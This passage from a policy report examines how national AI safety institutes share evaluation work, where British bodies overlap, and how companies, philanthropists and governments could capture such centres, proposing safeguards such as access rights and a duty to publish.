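Dividing the work can leave some members dependent on others. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined each member's published role in the three exercises. The leading institutes also ran the models and built the tools for scoring the answers. Kenya and Canada have no documented model runs in any of the exercises, and the US did not take part in the exercise on agents.

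Kenya's role grew. In the language exercise, its staff checked and analysed the Kiswahili answers. In the exercise on agents, they also wrote ten new tasks, out of 79 on fraud (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*). But Singapore ran those tasks and designed the scoring. The automated judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and the Network has no Indian member to check the Telugu and Hindi.

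Canada's similar position suggests that money is not the only explanation. It is unclear from the published records whether either country wanted to run models and could not, or preferred to contribute in other ways. A country that specialises in translation saves money on computing, but it can't easily check a result it doubts or test a new model when its own government asks. Adan and colleagues recommend that each participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the work. That would cost more, but it would give the Network more members able to take over if a leading institute dropped out.

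### Shared methods and the risk of competing guidance

As of November 2026, Adan and colleagues had found no published joint test after July 2025. Since July 2025, the Network has put more effort into agreeing how to test. The US center hosted a meeting of members in San Diego in December 2025, and members announced a preliminary consensus on automated evaluations in February 2026.

UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points of agreement. Evaluators should decide what a test is for before they run it, and report their methods fully enough for others to repeat the test. They should match the model's settings to the purpose of the test, look for faults in the transcripts, and describe each evaluation separately. Their main findings should make sense to non-specialists. They should state how uncertain their results are, and consider other languages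 and cultures.

Most of the eight points are ordinary good practice, but the pilot showed that capable teams can easily get different answers without them. If institutes report their methods in the same way, one can rely on another's result instead of repeating the work. This makes duplication easier to avoid, but the points don't specify which institute should test which model, so no institute is required to avoid it.

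The members left five questions open, and by July 2026 three institutes had each taken one. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), Singapore wrote about testing complete AI systems instead of models alone, Canada about what evaluators should publish, and France about what to test first when resources are short. This small-scale specialisation was probably easy to agree on because a discussion paper commits nobody to much, and other members can still disagree with it.

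The Network also finished its first guidance document that month, building on guidance NIST had already written. It is for outside evaluators and covers how to choose tests, keep results comparable, draw out a model's abilities and find faults. AISI published its own best-practice document for developers three months later, and the EU has its code of practice. Repeating a test at least provides more evidence, but a company gains little from a second guide on the same subject and loses time if the two conflict.

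Standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) have more experience and wider membership than the institutes. Araujo and colleagues worried that institutes which duplicated standards bodies' work could add bureaucracy and blur responsibility. But standards bodies are often slow, and the institutes can speed them up by supplying technical knowledge. It would be sensible for the institutes to test methods on current models and for the standards bodies to turn those that prove reliable into formal standards. The Network's guidance could serve as a draft for these standards.

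The United Nations includes China and many poorer countries that the Network leaves out. China has preferred to cooperate on AI mainly through the UN. Qiao and colleagues, in a study from a Beijing-based organisation, call for coordinated evaluations that produce comparable evidence. If China and the Network develop separate methods, researchers may have to test the same model twice before both sides accept the result.

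### The UK–Canada partnership

Two governments that already share intelligence can coordinate more closely than the whole Network. Britain and Canada agreed to cooperate on AI safety science in May 2024 and renewed the partnership on 13 October 2026. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) lists compatible security standards, more information sharing, and technical cooperation between the two institutes as priorities. The two governments can share sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance that also includes the US, Australia and New Zealand.

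The two governments are "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, so they have not promised either. Both would suit the institutes' different strengths. A Canadian researcher could spend six months at AISI learning to run a large cyber test and take that knowledge home, without Canada having to build its own test network. Whether the visitor could work on unreleased models would depend on AISI's agreements with the companies.

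In a coordinated evaluation, the institutes could split the subjects, as Britain and the US did with o1, or each test the same danger in a different way. Splitting the subjects lets them cover more, but using different methods on one danger makes more sense if it is especially serious or if a surprising first result needs checking. Canada has no documented model runs in the Network's joint exercises, so running part of the tests would also increase its institute's capacity. The partners could judge their success by whether Canadian staff could later repeat such a test without British help.

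### Overlap inside Britain

Britain has created so many bodies that it now has some of the same problems at home. The table compares five of them by their main work. The Alan Turing Institute covers more than AI safety, but it takes part in much of the same work.

| Body | Main work | Where it meets the others |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Tests advanced models, studies safeguards and advises ministers | Shares a subject with each of the other four |
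| Laboratory for AI Security Research | Studies the security of AI systems and AI's effects on cyber security | AISI's cyber research; the Turing is a partner |
| Centre for AI Measurement | Helps to develop tools and methods for testing AI | AISI's evaluation methods; standards work with the Turing |
| Alan Turing Institute | Data science and AI, with an emphasis on defence and national security | The security laboratory; AISI's national security work |
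| AI Biosecurity Lab | Uses AI to detect biological threats and speed up vaccines and treatments | AISI's tests of models' biological abilities |

The clearest overlap is between AISI and the Centre for AI Measurement. The contract notice on Find a Tender (2026) calls for the centre to research how to evaluate AI systems, "with a focus on highly capable AI systems", which is close to what AISI does. The centre must also help companies to develop and check their own products for testing AI, which is less central to AISI. The two could divide the work by customer, with AISI testing frontier models for the government and the centre helping businesses to test the AI they buy or sell. They would still need many of the same methods, and should share them.

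The centre's contract also includes sharing knowledge with international partners, while AISI coordinates the International Network. A foreign institute that wanted to discuss British testing methods could reasonably approach either. A third British body, the AI Standards Hub, is involved in standards. The Turing led the hub in 2024, and NPL, which runs the centre, is a founding partner. If the hub took AISI's tested methods to the international committees, British experts would be less likely to bring competing proposals.

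The Laboratory for AI Security Research overlaps with AISI in a different way. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford University to Lead AI Security Research Through New National Laboratory Partnership*, Oxford's researchers will study the security of AI systems, the risks in AI supply chains and how ready countries are for AI-related cyber threats. AISI focuses more on what frontier models can do and how well their safeguards work. The National Cyber Security Centre is a partner in the laboratory and also reviewed the design of AISI's Zero Energy test, so it is well placed to notice if the two start the same project.

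Any duplication here would waste little money. The laboratory launched with £8.22 million, about an eighth of AISI's planned budget for 2025/26. Even if half of the laboratory's work repeated AISI's, the cost would be around £4 million. Tying up several scarce specialists in duplicate projects could matter more.

Competition for people may be a bigger problem than duplication between AISI and the AI Biosecurity Lab. AISI tests whether a model could help someone cause an outbreak, while the lab will use models to detect and treat one. But both need scientists who understand biology and frontier AI, and the Cabinet Office expects the lab to attract leading technical talent in the same way as AISI. Both also depend on the same AI companies for access to models. The lab could use AISI's results to decide which threats to prepare for first, and regular staff exchanges would help with that.

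Overlapping remits are not enough to show that money was wasted. An auditor would need to compare which models each body tested, which methods it used, how much staff time the work took and whether the bodies knew about each other's results. If AISI and the Centre for AI Measurement unknowingly built the same testing tool, one of them wasted its effort, but a second test of the same model may be worth its cost if they use different methods and compare their results.

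## Capture by companies, private funders and governments

Capture can do more harm than duplication because it can turn a whole centre to the wrong purpose, not just waste part of its effort. AI safety centres study the products of a few companies, usually need those companies' consent to do so, and recruit from the same small group of specialists as the companies. Most also answer to ministers who want AI companies to invest in their country. There is good evidence that these channels of influence exist, but much less that companies have used them to change a centre's findings. The best-documented case of interference, in the US, involves a government rather than a company.

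### A test for capture

The modern theory of capture comes from *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), in which the University of Chicago economist George Stigler argued that industries generally seek out regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A state can, for example, subsidise companies, keep out new competitors and hold back substitute products. A rule worth millions to one industry may cost each voter only a few pence, so the industry has good reason to organise and offer politicians votes and money, while voters have little reason even to find out about the rule. Stigler tested this on the weight limits that American states set for lorries in the early 1930s. Limits tended to be higher where many farms had lorries, and where railways carried freight over long distances and so had less to fear from road competition.

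AISI and the US center cannot grant licences or keep out competitors, so they are less valuable to a company than a regulator would be. But a company can also gain when an agency withholds what it knows. Laffont and Tirole (1991), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, modelled a legislature that relies on an agency to learn a company's costs, where the company profits if the agency withholds that information. A testing centre is in much the same position as that agency. If a model earns £50 million a month, a bad test result that delayed its release by one month would cost the company almost as much as AISI's planned core budget for 2026/27.

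Definitions of capture vary widely. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, whose definition covers any process by which special interests affect what the state does. That would include a company that persuades officials with a good argument. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, ask for much more, including evidence that policy moved away from the public interest and that the industry intended this. Intent is very hard to prove from outside, so a more practical test for a research centre has three conditions:

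- A narrow interest has a channel through which it can influence the centre.
- The centre's choices shift towards what that interest wants, compared with what the centre would otherwise have done.
- The centre's public purpose suffers as a result.

Close contact meets only the first condition. If an OpenAI engineer points out a fault in one of AISI's tests and AISI corrects it, the company has influenced the centre to the public's benefit. The narrow interest does not have to be a company. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on neglected risks of AI, applies the term "capture" to regulators who favour any special interest group over the general public.

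Capture can happen without anyone behaving badly, as *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out. An official who hears mostly from companies may sincerely come to see things their way. According to *Law Proofing the Future*, this is more likely where technology changes fast, companies know much more than officials, and a few companies hold most of the resources. All three are true of frontier AI.

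The second condition is the hardest to check, because nobody can observe what a centre would have done without the influence. For ordinary regulation, researchers have dealt with this problem by comparing drafts with final versions. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006), cited in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), examined 40 American federal rules and the public comments on them. It found that agencies tended to change rules in the direction business commenters wanted, but not in the direction other groups wanted. Anyone could make the same comparison for the US center's guidance. NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on the center's draft advice about measuring "uplift", the extra ability that AI gives a person.

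A centre could also compare how it treats companies that support it with how it treats others, though it would have few cases to compare. Suppose AISI published eight of 20 critical findings about contributors and 12 of 20 about other companies. Even if AISI treated both groups alike and published half of all such findings, a gap at least that large, in either direction, would arise by chance about 27% of the time. Outsiders could not make this comparison because AISI does not publish a list of the findings it has kept private.

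The main study of capture in AI policy is *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), which draws on interviews with 17 AI policy experts about which outcomes would count as capture in the US and how companies try to bring them about. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, which means getting officials to focus on some issues and neglect others. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, ten influence over academics, and nine control of the information that officials receive. Seven mentioned officials' tendency to defer to people of high status, and seven mentioned influence over the media.

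The experts mostly feared that capture would lead to weak rules, no rules, or rules that put too much weight on some goals. Stigler, by contrast, described industries that want regulation to keep out competitors. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* supports the experts' view, finding that technology companies have seldom lobbied for such regulation in recent decades. It adds that professions threatened by AI, such as law and medicine, could also put pressure on a central AI regulator.

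Wei and colleagues' interviews are good evidence of which channels informed people worry about, but not of how often companies succeed, and they concern American policy in general more than research centres. The study recommended building more technical expertise inside government. AISI and the US center exist to do this, so they are a defence against capture as well as a possible target.

### Model access that a developer can withdraw

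Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 is the clearest public case of a developer deciding when AISI could see a model. In August, 60 British politicians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking the safety commitments it had made at the Seoul summit. Google DeepMind told Time that it had given AISI the model only after the public release, but said that it was meeting its commitments and that the institute was among the outside bodies that had tested the model. Companies had agreed at Seoul to consider outside evaluations where appropriate, and that wording is loose enough for both sides to claim to be right.

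The Gemini case shows that a channel for company influence exists, but there is no sign that AISI changed its work to please Google. The strongest evidence that AISI has accommodated companies is older and fairly weak. When AISI published its first results in May 2024, it identified five models by colour instead of name, so readers could not tell which company's safeguards had failed. The companies may have made anonymity a condition of access, or AISI may have chosen it while its methods were new. AISI has since published critical results for named models, including several from OpenAI and Anthropic.

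Other evidence suggests that AISI is still willing to find fault. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with its Mythos and Fable models listed several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by the US center. A captured institute would probably not keep telling companies about flaws in their models, though it might if it reported them privately and softened what it told the public. The documents therefore only partly settle whether AISI has been captured.

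AISI has said formally that it is not a regulator and does not certify models as safe. This limits the harm if a company withholds a model, because no one can point to an official approval, but it does not help a minister who needs to know what the model can do.

In the US, the threat of regulation may have helped the center get access. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) noted that the center announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI a day after reports that the administration might require clearance before new models are released. If companies cooperate partly to avoid being forced to, they will have less reason to cooperate once the threat fades. The terms of the agreements are also hard to check. In an August letter to the Commerce Secretary, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition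 with China, cited reports that the center had removed documents about its testing agreements.

### Benchmarks and credits from companies

Companies can influence a centre by giving it the tools it uses to judge them. In October 2026 the data company Scale AI published DualChem, a set of tests it produced through a partnership with the US center. FedScoop reported that the tests are meant to help government agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry.

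Scale has commercial ties to AI developers. It sells them data and testing services, and in June 2025 Meta, which builds frontier models, bought 49% of the company. Scale could favour its customers or Meta without falsifying anything, by choosing the kinds of question their models handle well or by letting some developers see the questions earlier than others. There is no public evidence that it has done either. The center would say that such joint work is part of its purpose, since NIST describes it as the place where industry and government collaborate on research and testing.

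The center could check DualChem independently of Scale, at reasonable cost, by writing a second set of chemistry questions, keeping them secret, and seeing whether the models rank in roughly the same order on both sets. If Meta's models did much better on Scale's questions than on the secret ones, officials would know to look further.

Credits can also affect what a centre studies. A centre with a large balance from one company may test that company's models more often, which could benefit the public if the extra testing finds more flaws. The centre may also be slower to study whether a smaller or rival model would do the same job. The AI Biosecurity Lab, which depends heavily on credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, will be the first large British test of this, but it is too new to show any effect.

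### Staff who move between companies and centres

Several senior people at the British and American institutes came from frontier developers, and some have left to work for one. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Jade Leung worked on governance at OpenAI, and Elizabeth Kelly went from the US institute to Anthropic. Nobody has shown that any of them favoured a past or future employer.

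Evidence from older agencies shows that the risk of capture is real, but that officials who later join companies are not always more lenient. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, found that American patent examiners granted significantly more patents to the companies that later hired them, and were also more lenient with other companies that might have hired them. deHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015), in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, studied 336 lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission. On average, those who later took private-sector jobs seemed to have enforced the law more aggressively, perhaps to show off their skills, though some groups of lawyers did the opposite.

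A tester at AISI who wants to impress an AI company has an incentive to find serious flaws in its models, because the company needs good testers, but probably also an incentive not to argue publicly that it should delay a model. The danger of capture is therefore greatest among the directors who decide what to publish and what to tell ministers.

Guarding too strictly against capture can also damage a centre. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead the US centre, and removed him within days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* relayed a Washington Post report that officials removed him when the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. But in The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026), a department official thanked Burns and said only that the department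 had decided to move in another direction.

If the Post is right, this was not an ordinary conflict-of-interest rule, which would have applied equally to his time at OpenAI and which Burns could have met by selling any shares and staying out of decisions about Anthropic. A centre will lose many of the people who know how the models work if it excludes everyone with experience at a frontier developer. When a government excludes people from one company it dislikes, the centre's remaining staff also have a reason to avoid appearing friendly to that company.

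### Advisory seats

Advisers can affect a centre's work without joining its staff. For example, the Alignment Project's advisory board includes a scientist from Google DeepMind. He probably understands the proposals better than most people, but may also know which ones would help his employer. AISI reduces the risk of capture by leading the project itself, and could reduce it further by publishing which decisions each adviser stayed out of.

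In 2025 the White House gave David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised President Trump on AI, waivers from conflict-of-interest rules so that he could work on AI policy. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that he left that post in 2026 to join the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, and that an official at the National Economic Council now carries on his AI policy work. ABC News reported that Trump has since commissioned a report on AI's risks from the council.

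The council does not supervise the US center, but its report may shape what the government asks the center to do. An investor could have a financial interest in which risks the report emphasises. The report's effect can't be measured until the council publishes it. The best check would then be to compare its conclusions with the center's own test results, which will be difficult if those results stay private.

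### Philanthropic money and the research agenda

Philanthropists paid for much of the early research on extreme risks from AI, when few governments were interested. The largest funder was Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, which gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Critics fear that such donors have persuaded governments to focus on catastrophes and neglect harms that people already suffer.

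The best-known dispute concerned the US institute. In December 2023, leading members of both parties on the House Science Committee wrote to NIST after reports that the institute planned to work with RAND. RAND, a research organisation, had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year. The letter questioned the quality of much AI safety research and asked how NIST would choose whom to fund. NIST replied that it had made no funding decisions and was considering a competitive process. The dispute did not produce evidence that a donor had changed the institute's programme.

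Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, studied how researchers responded when the US National Institutes of Health offered money for particular topics, and found that it took substantial funding to move a scientist even slightly away from their existing work. Donors probably have more effect on students than on established scientists, because students have not yet chosen a subject, and much AI safety philanthropy has gone to them. A fellowship that brings 100 young people into research on loss of control will shape the field for longer than a grant to a professor who would have studied it anyway.

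*Brainrot* argues that existing priorities have left out two risks, the loss of human skills and addiction to AI products. This gap can appear without any donor opposing work on these subjects, because researchers will mostly study what most of the available money is for. AISI's study of emotional reliance on AI suggests that its agenda extends beyond catastrophes. The public pays its core budget, so a donor who withdrew could not close the institute, whereas a small university centre with a single donor has much less protection.

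Philanthropic money can also protect researchers from company influence. A university group that needs costly computing may have a choice between funding from a foundation and funding from a frontier AI developer, and the foundation usually doesn't sell AI models. The case for foundation money is weaker when the donor's wealth depends on AI shares.

### What industry funding does to AI research

Research on industry funding offers stronger evidence about which subjects researchers choose than about what they conclude. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared papers from five leading AI companies with papers from six American universities. It identified 1,178 safety and reliability papers among 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025. The companies' researchers increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing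 before release, and gave less attention to problems that appear once people use a model, such as bias. The study also found large gaps in research on health care, finance, misinformation and addictive features.

That is a comparison of employers, so it does not show that company grants pull university researchers in the same direction. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity, and Larger Recency Bias* (Gnewuch, Wahle and colleagues, 2025) examines funding directly, using almost 50,000 papers from ten major AI conferences between 1998 and 2022. The share with industry funding rose from under 2% in 2015 to more than 11% in 2020. Industry-funded papers were more likely than others to become highly cited, and they increasingly cited one another. Companies may simply choose researchers who are already successful, the same selection problem that affects studies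 of centres of excellence.

The closest evidence that industry ties are associated with researchers' choice of topic comes from research on social media. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, found that half of the studies in top journals had authors with disclosable ties to industry through past funding, collaboration or employment. Most had not disclosed them. Studies with such ties were less likely to examine the effects of a platform's own design. The same pattern would be a serious problem in AI safety, where a company's design choices are often what needs studying. The correlation does not show that industry ties change what researchers study, since researchers interested in other questions may be more willing to work with companies.

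*Cutting the Innovation Engine* (Babina, He and colleagues, 2023) provides better evidence of cause and effect. It followed researchers at 22 American universities whose narrow fields suffered large, temporary cuts in federal funding. Private money replaced part of what they lost. The researchers then published less, especially high-quality basic research, and produced more company-owned patents. The study covers many sciences, not AI safety in particular, but it suggests that cutting a public centre's grants could change what its former grant-holders study, even if no company set out to influence them.

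The strongest evidence on whether funders influence a study's conclusions comes from medicine. *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 75 papers that compared drug and device studies by who paid for them. Company-sponsored studies were about 27% more likely to report favourable results and 34% more likely to reach favourable conclusions. Ordinary measures of quality did not explain the difference. Company-funded trials were often well run, but a company can test its drug against a weak competitor or leave a disappointing trial unpublished.

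An AI company could do the equivalent, for example by paying for a comparison between its model and a rival's old one. No comparable review exists for AI safety, partly because few studies in the field ask exactly the same question. The medical figures give some idea of what might happen if companies came to fund most independent evaluation, but they shouldn't be applied to AISI, which chooses its own tests and pays its own researchers.

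### The US center and the White House

Reuters, citing The Information, reported that in about April 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials to co-manage the US center: Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director.

According to *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), from Senator Ted Budd's office, the president's June executive order told agencies other than CAISI to set up a classified process for testing models' cyber abilities. The order lets the director of the National Security Agency decide when to share results with developers and researchers. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarised a Wall Street Journal report that Cairncross was among the officials who had told CAISI to stop publishing.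 Some in the administration thought the order had assigned work CAISI was already doing to a new group. The Journal's sources expected CAISI to keep testing models internally.

Members of both parties objected, including Budd, a Republican. Khanna complained that recent evaluations of Chinese models had left out censorship and propaganda, although the president, in his AI Action Plan, had told the center to study both. He asked Lutnick to justify by 1 September the removal of two directors, the missing documents and the block on publishing.

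The Associated Press reported, in a story ABC News carried on 8 November, that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The center still had no permanent leader, although Axios had reported in July that the Commerce Department expected to name one within weeks. A department official said then that Chris Fall's appointment was always meant to be temporary. The center's allocation was still $10 million a year.

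The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions, but said in a statement that Trump had set up a "Super Intelligence Force" and would ensure continued American leadership. A White House official had earlier explained the staff move to The Information, saying that poor coordination with the Commerce Department showed that the center's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes decisions about AI. Some people told the Associated Press that the change could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money.

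Two weeks later, on 23 November, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office* that Clayton would temporarily run the National Cyber Director's office while Kirsten Davies, the nominee for the post, sought Senate confirmation. Clayton was already Director of National Intelligence and had coordinated the administration's AI policy since October. If the center's reporting line reached that office, as The Information's account suggests, its staff would now answer partly to the head of the intelligence agencies.

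The center still publishes guidance and at least some work on Chinese models, despite the claim that it has stopped publishing. NIST and AISI released a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July, a month after the reported instruction. NIST's website also lists an item on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released in August, along with advice on handling incidents and the draft on uplift. But the public seems to have lost the center's regular, full reports on frontier models.

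The first condition of the three-part test is clearly met, because White House officials helped manage the center and reportedly told it what not to publish. The second is probably met too, since the center changed its behaviour after the reported instruction. On the third, some secrecy is defensible, because a detailed account of how a model breaks into networks would help criminals. But the results on Chinese propaganda would not help an attacker, so this reason does not explain why they are missing. Staff shortages or diplomacy might explain it, but the administration has not said so.

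The Trump administration has also not been open about the system replacing the center's public work. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had not released the voluntary testing framework it completed in August. The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued for records and reached an agreement with the government in September, but the cyber office then declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

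Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might mute findings to please the technology industry. The evidence fits political control better than company control. OpenAI, one of the companies most likely to gain if the center published less, had asked policymakers to give the center more money and support. The center's priorities had also moved towards the administration's economic aims. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for the center, including the spread of AI through the American economy and foreign adoption of American AI. Both benefit American developers, but an elected government chose them openly. The instruction not to publish is much harder to defend, because it limits what the public can learn about risks the center has already found.

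### The change in AISI's remit

The UK's renaming of its AI Safety Institute in February 2025 raises a similar but milder question about government influence. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced that the renamed AI Security Institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime. It would set up a team with the Home Office to study criminal uses of AI, including fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

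The 2023 plan had been broader, listing effects on society among the institute's subjects alongside dangerous abilities, the security of AI systems and loss of control. The Ada Lovelace Institute said it was deeply concerned that the government had explicitly removed bias from its own institute's scope. Kyle replied that the work would not change and that the new name reflected a clearer focus.

Critics also noticed the timing. Three days before the renaming, Britain and the US had declined to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration. At the summit, Vice-President JD Vance had attacked excessive concern with safety. On the day of the renaming, the British government announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. A government that wanted to please Washington or attract AI companies would have had reason to drop the word "safety" and the subject of bias. But no documents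 or testimony show that either motive decided the matter, and a government worried about weapons and crime could have made the same choice.

There is a strong case that this was legitimate democratic direction. An elected minister made the decision in public, Parliament could question him about it, and a later minister can reverse it. AISI cannot study everything on a limited budget. Britain's equality and data protection regulators deal with unfair treatment by AI, although neither tests frontier models on AISI's scale. If ministers could never change a public centre's subjects, its founding staff would have more say than voters over how it spends public money.

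AISI's later work also counts against capture. It continued to study persuasion and emotional reliance, started a large international fund for alignment research, and kept finding weaknesses in companies' safeguards. In November 2026 its directors sent the Prime Minister a letter that a company seeking investors would not have welcomed. The public did lose something, because no other British body has AISI's combination of skills and access to study bias in frontier models. But the change looks like a debatable choice of priorities by the people entitled to make it.

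The British and American cases suggest that ministers may reasonably decide what a publicly funded centre studies, provided they do so openly and give reasons, but that they have a much weaker claim to decide what it reports.

### Safeguards for each channel

Each safeguard closes a particular channel, so a centre with strong rules on shareholdings can still lose its access to models the next day.

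| Channel | Safeguard | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| A developer withholds a model | A legal right to demand information and test models | EU AI Office; not AISI or the US center |
| Officials or companies suppress findings | A duty to publish | Apparently no national institute |
| Staff or advisers favour a company | Disclosure, sale of shares, and limits on later jobs | Civil servants in the UK, US and EU; rules for outside advisers vary |
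| Companies supply too much of the budget | A cap on their share, including credits | No published cap at any of the centres discussed here |
| One donor sets the agenda | Several independent funders | Alignment Project; African Hub, through two governments |
| A minister removes an unwelcome director | A fixed term with protection from dismissal | Neither AISI nor the US center |

A legal right of access would make the most difference to AISI, because it would no longer need to consider whether criticising a company might lose it access to the next model. It would still need companies' help with some tests, and a company fighting the institute in court may send documents instead of engineers. Parliament could limit this problem by keeping voluntary agreements for close technical work and reserving legal powers for when a company refuses access.

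A duty to publish would have been the most useful protection in the American case, but the House bill on the US center does not include one. Such a duty could follow the US law on clinical trials, which requires the sponsors of many trials to register them and post results within a year of completion, so outsiders can at least see which results are missing. An AI centre could register each evaluation when it starts, using a code if the model is secret, and publish a summary within, say, six months. It could leave out details that would help attackers, and an independent person could check that it did not use this exception to hide embarrassing results.

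Conflict-of-interest rules are the best-developed safeguard against capture. US federal employees commit a crime if they take part in decisions that affect their own financial interests without a waiver. Former officials in the UK and the EU may need approval for new jobs for up to two years after leaving office. These rules matter a good deal for AI researchers, whose shares in a previous employer can be worth far more than a public salary. But long waiting periods would discourage people from joining a centre. Most technical staff probably only need to sell their shares and stay out of tests of their former employer's models for a year or two.

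A cap on company money has to limit the combined total as well as each company's share. If the only rule is that no company may give more than 20% of a centre's income, four companies could give 15% each and together supply 60%. The cap also needs a rule for valuing credits. A low cap would have ruled out the AI Biosecurity Lab in its present form, so a government would have to choose between the extra resources and independence from companies.

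Having several funders helps protect a centre from capture only if they want different things. Three foundations that share a view of AI risk, or three companies that sell similar models, may push a centre in the same direction. The Alignment Project is better in this respect because its funders include governments, companies and foundations. But many of them could withdraw at the same time if the AI industry had a bad year, since some of the philanthropic money also comes from technology fortunes.

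Fixed terms would have made the American center's leadership more stable only if they came with real protection from dismissal, which may be difficult to provide in the US. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not stop a president from dismissing the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau at will. A lower-ranking official such as the center's director may be in a different legal position. Congress could also require the Commerce Secretary to publish reasons for any dismissal within a few days. This would not prevent a dismissal, but it would discourage removing a director for an unwelcome finding. In Britain, Parliament is free to give AISI's director a protected term, though it would first have to establish the institute in law.
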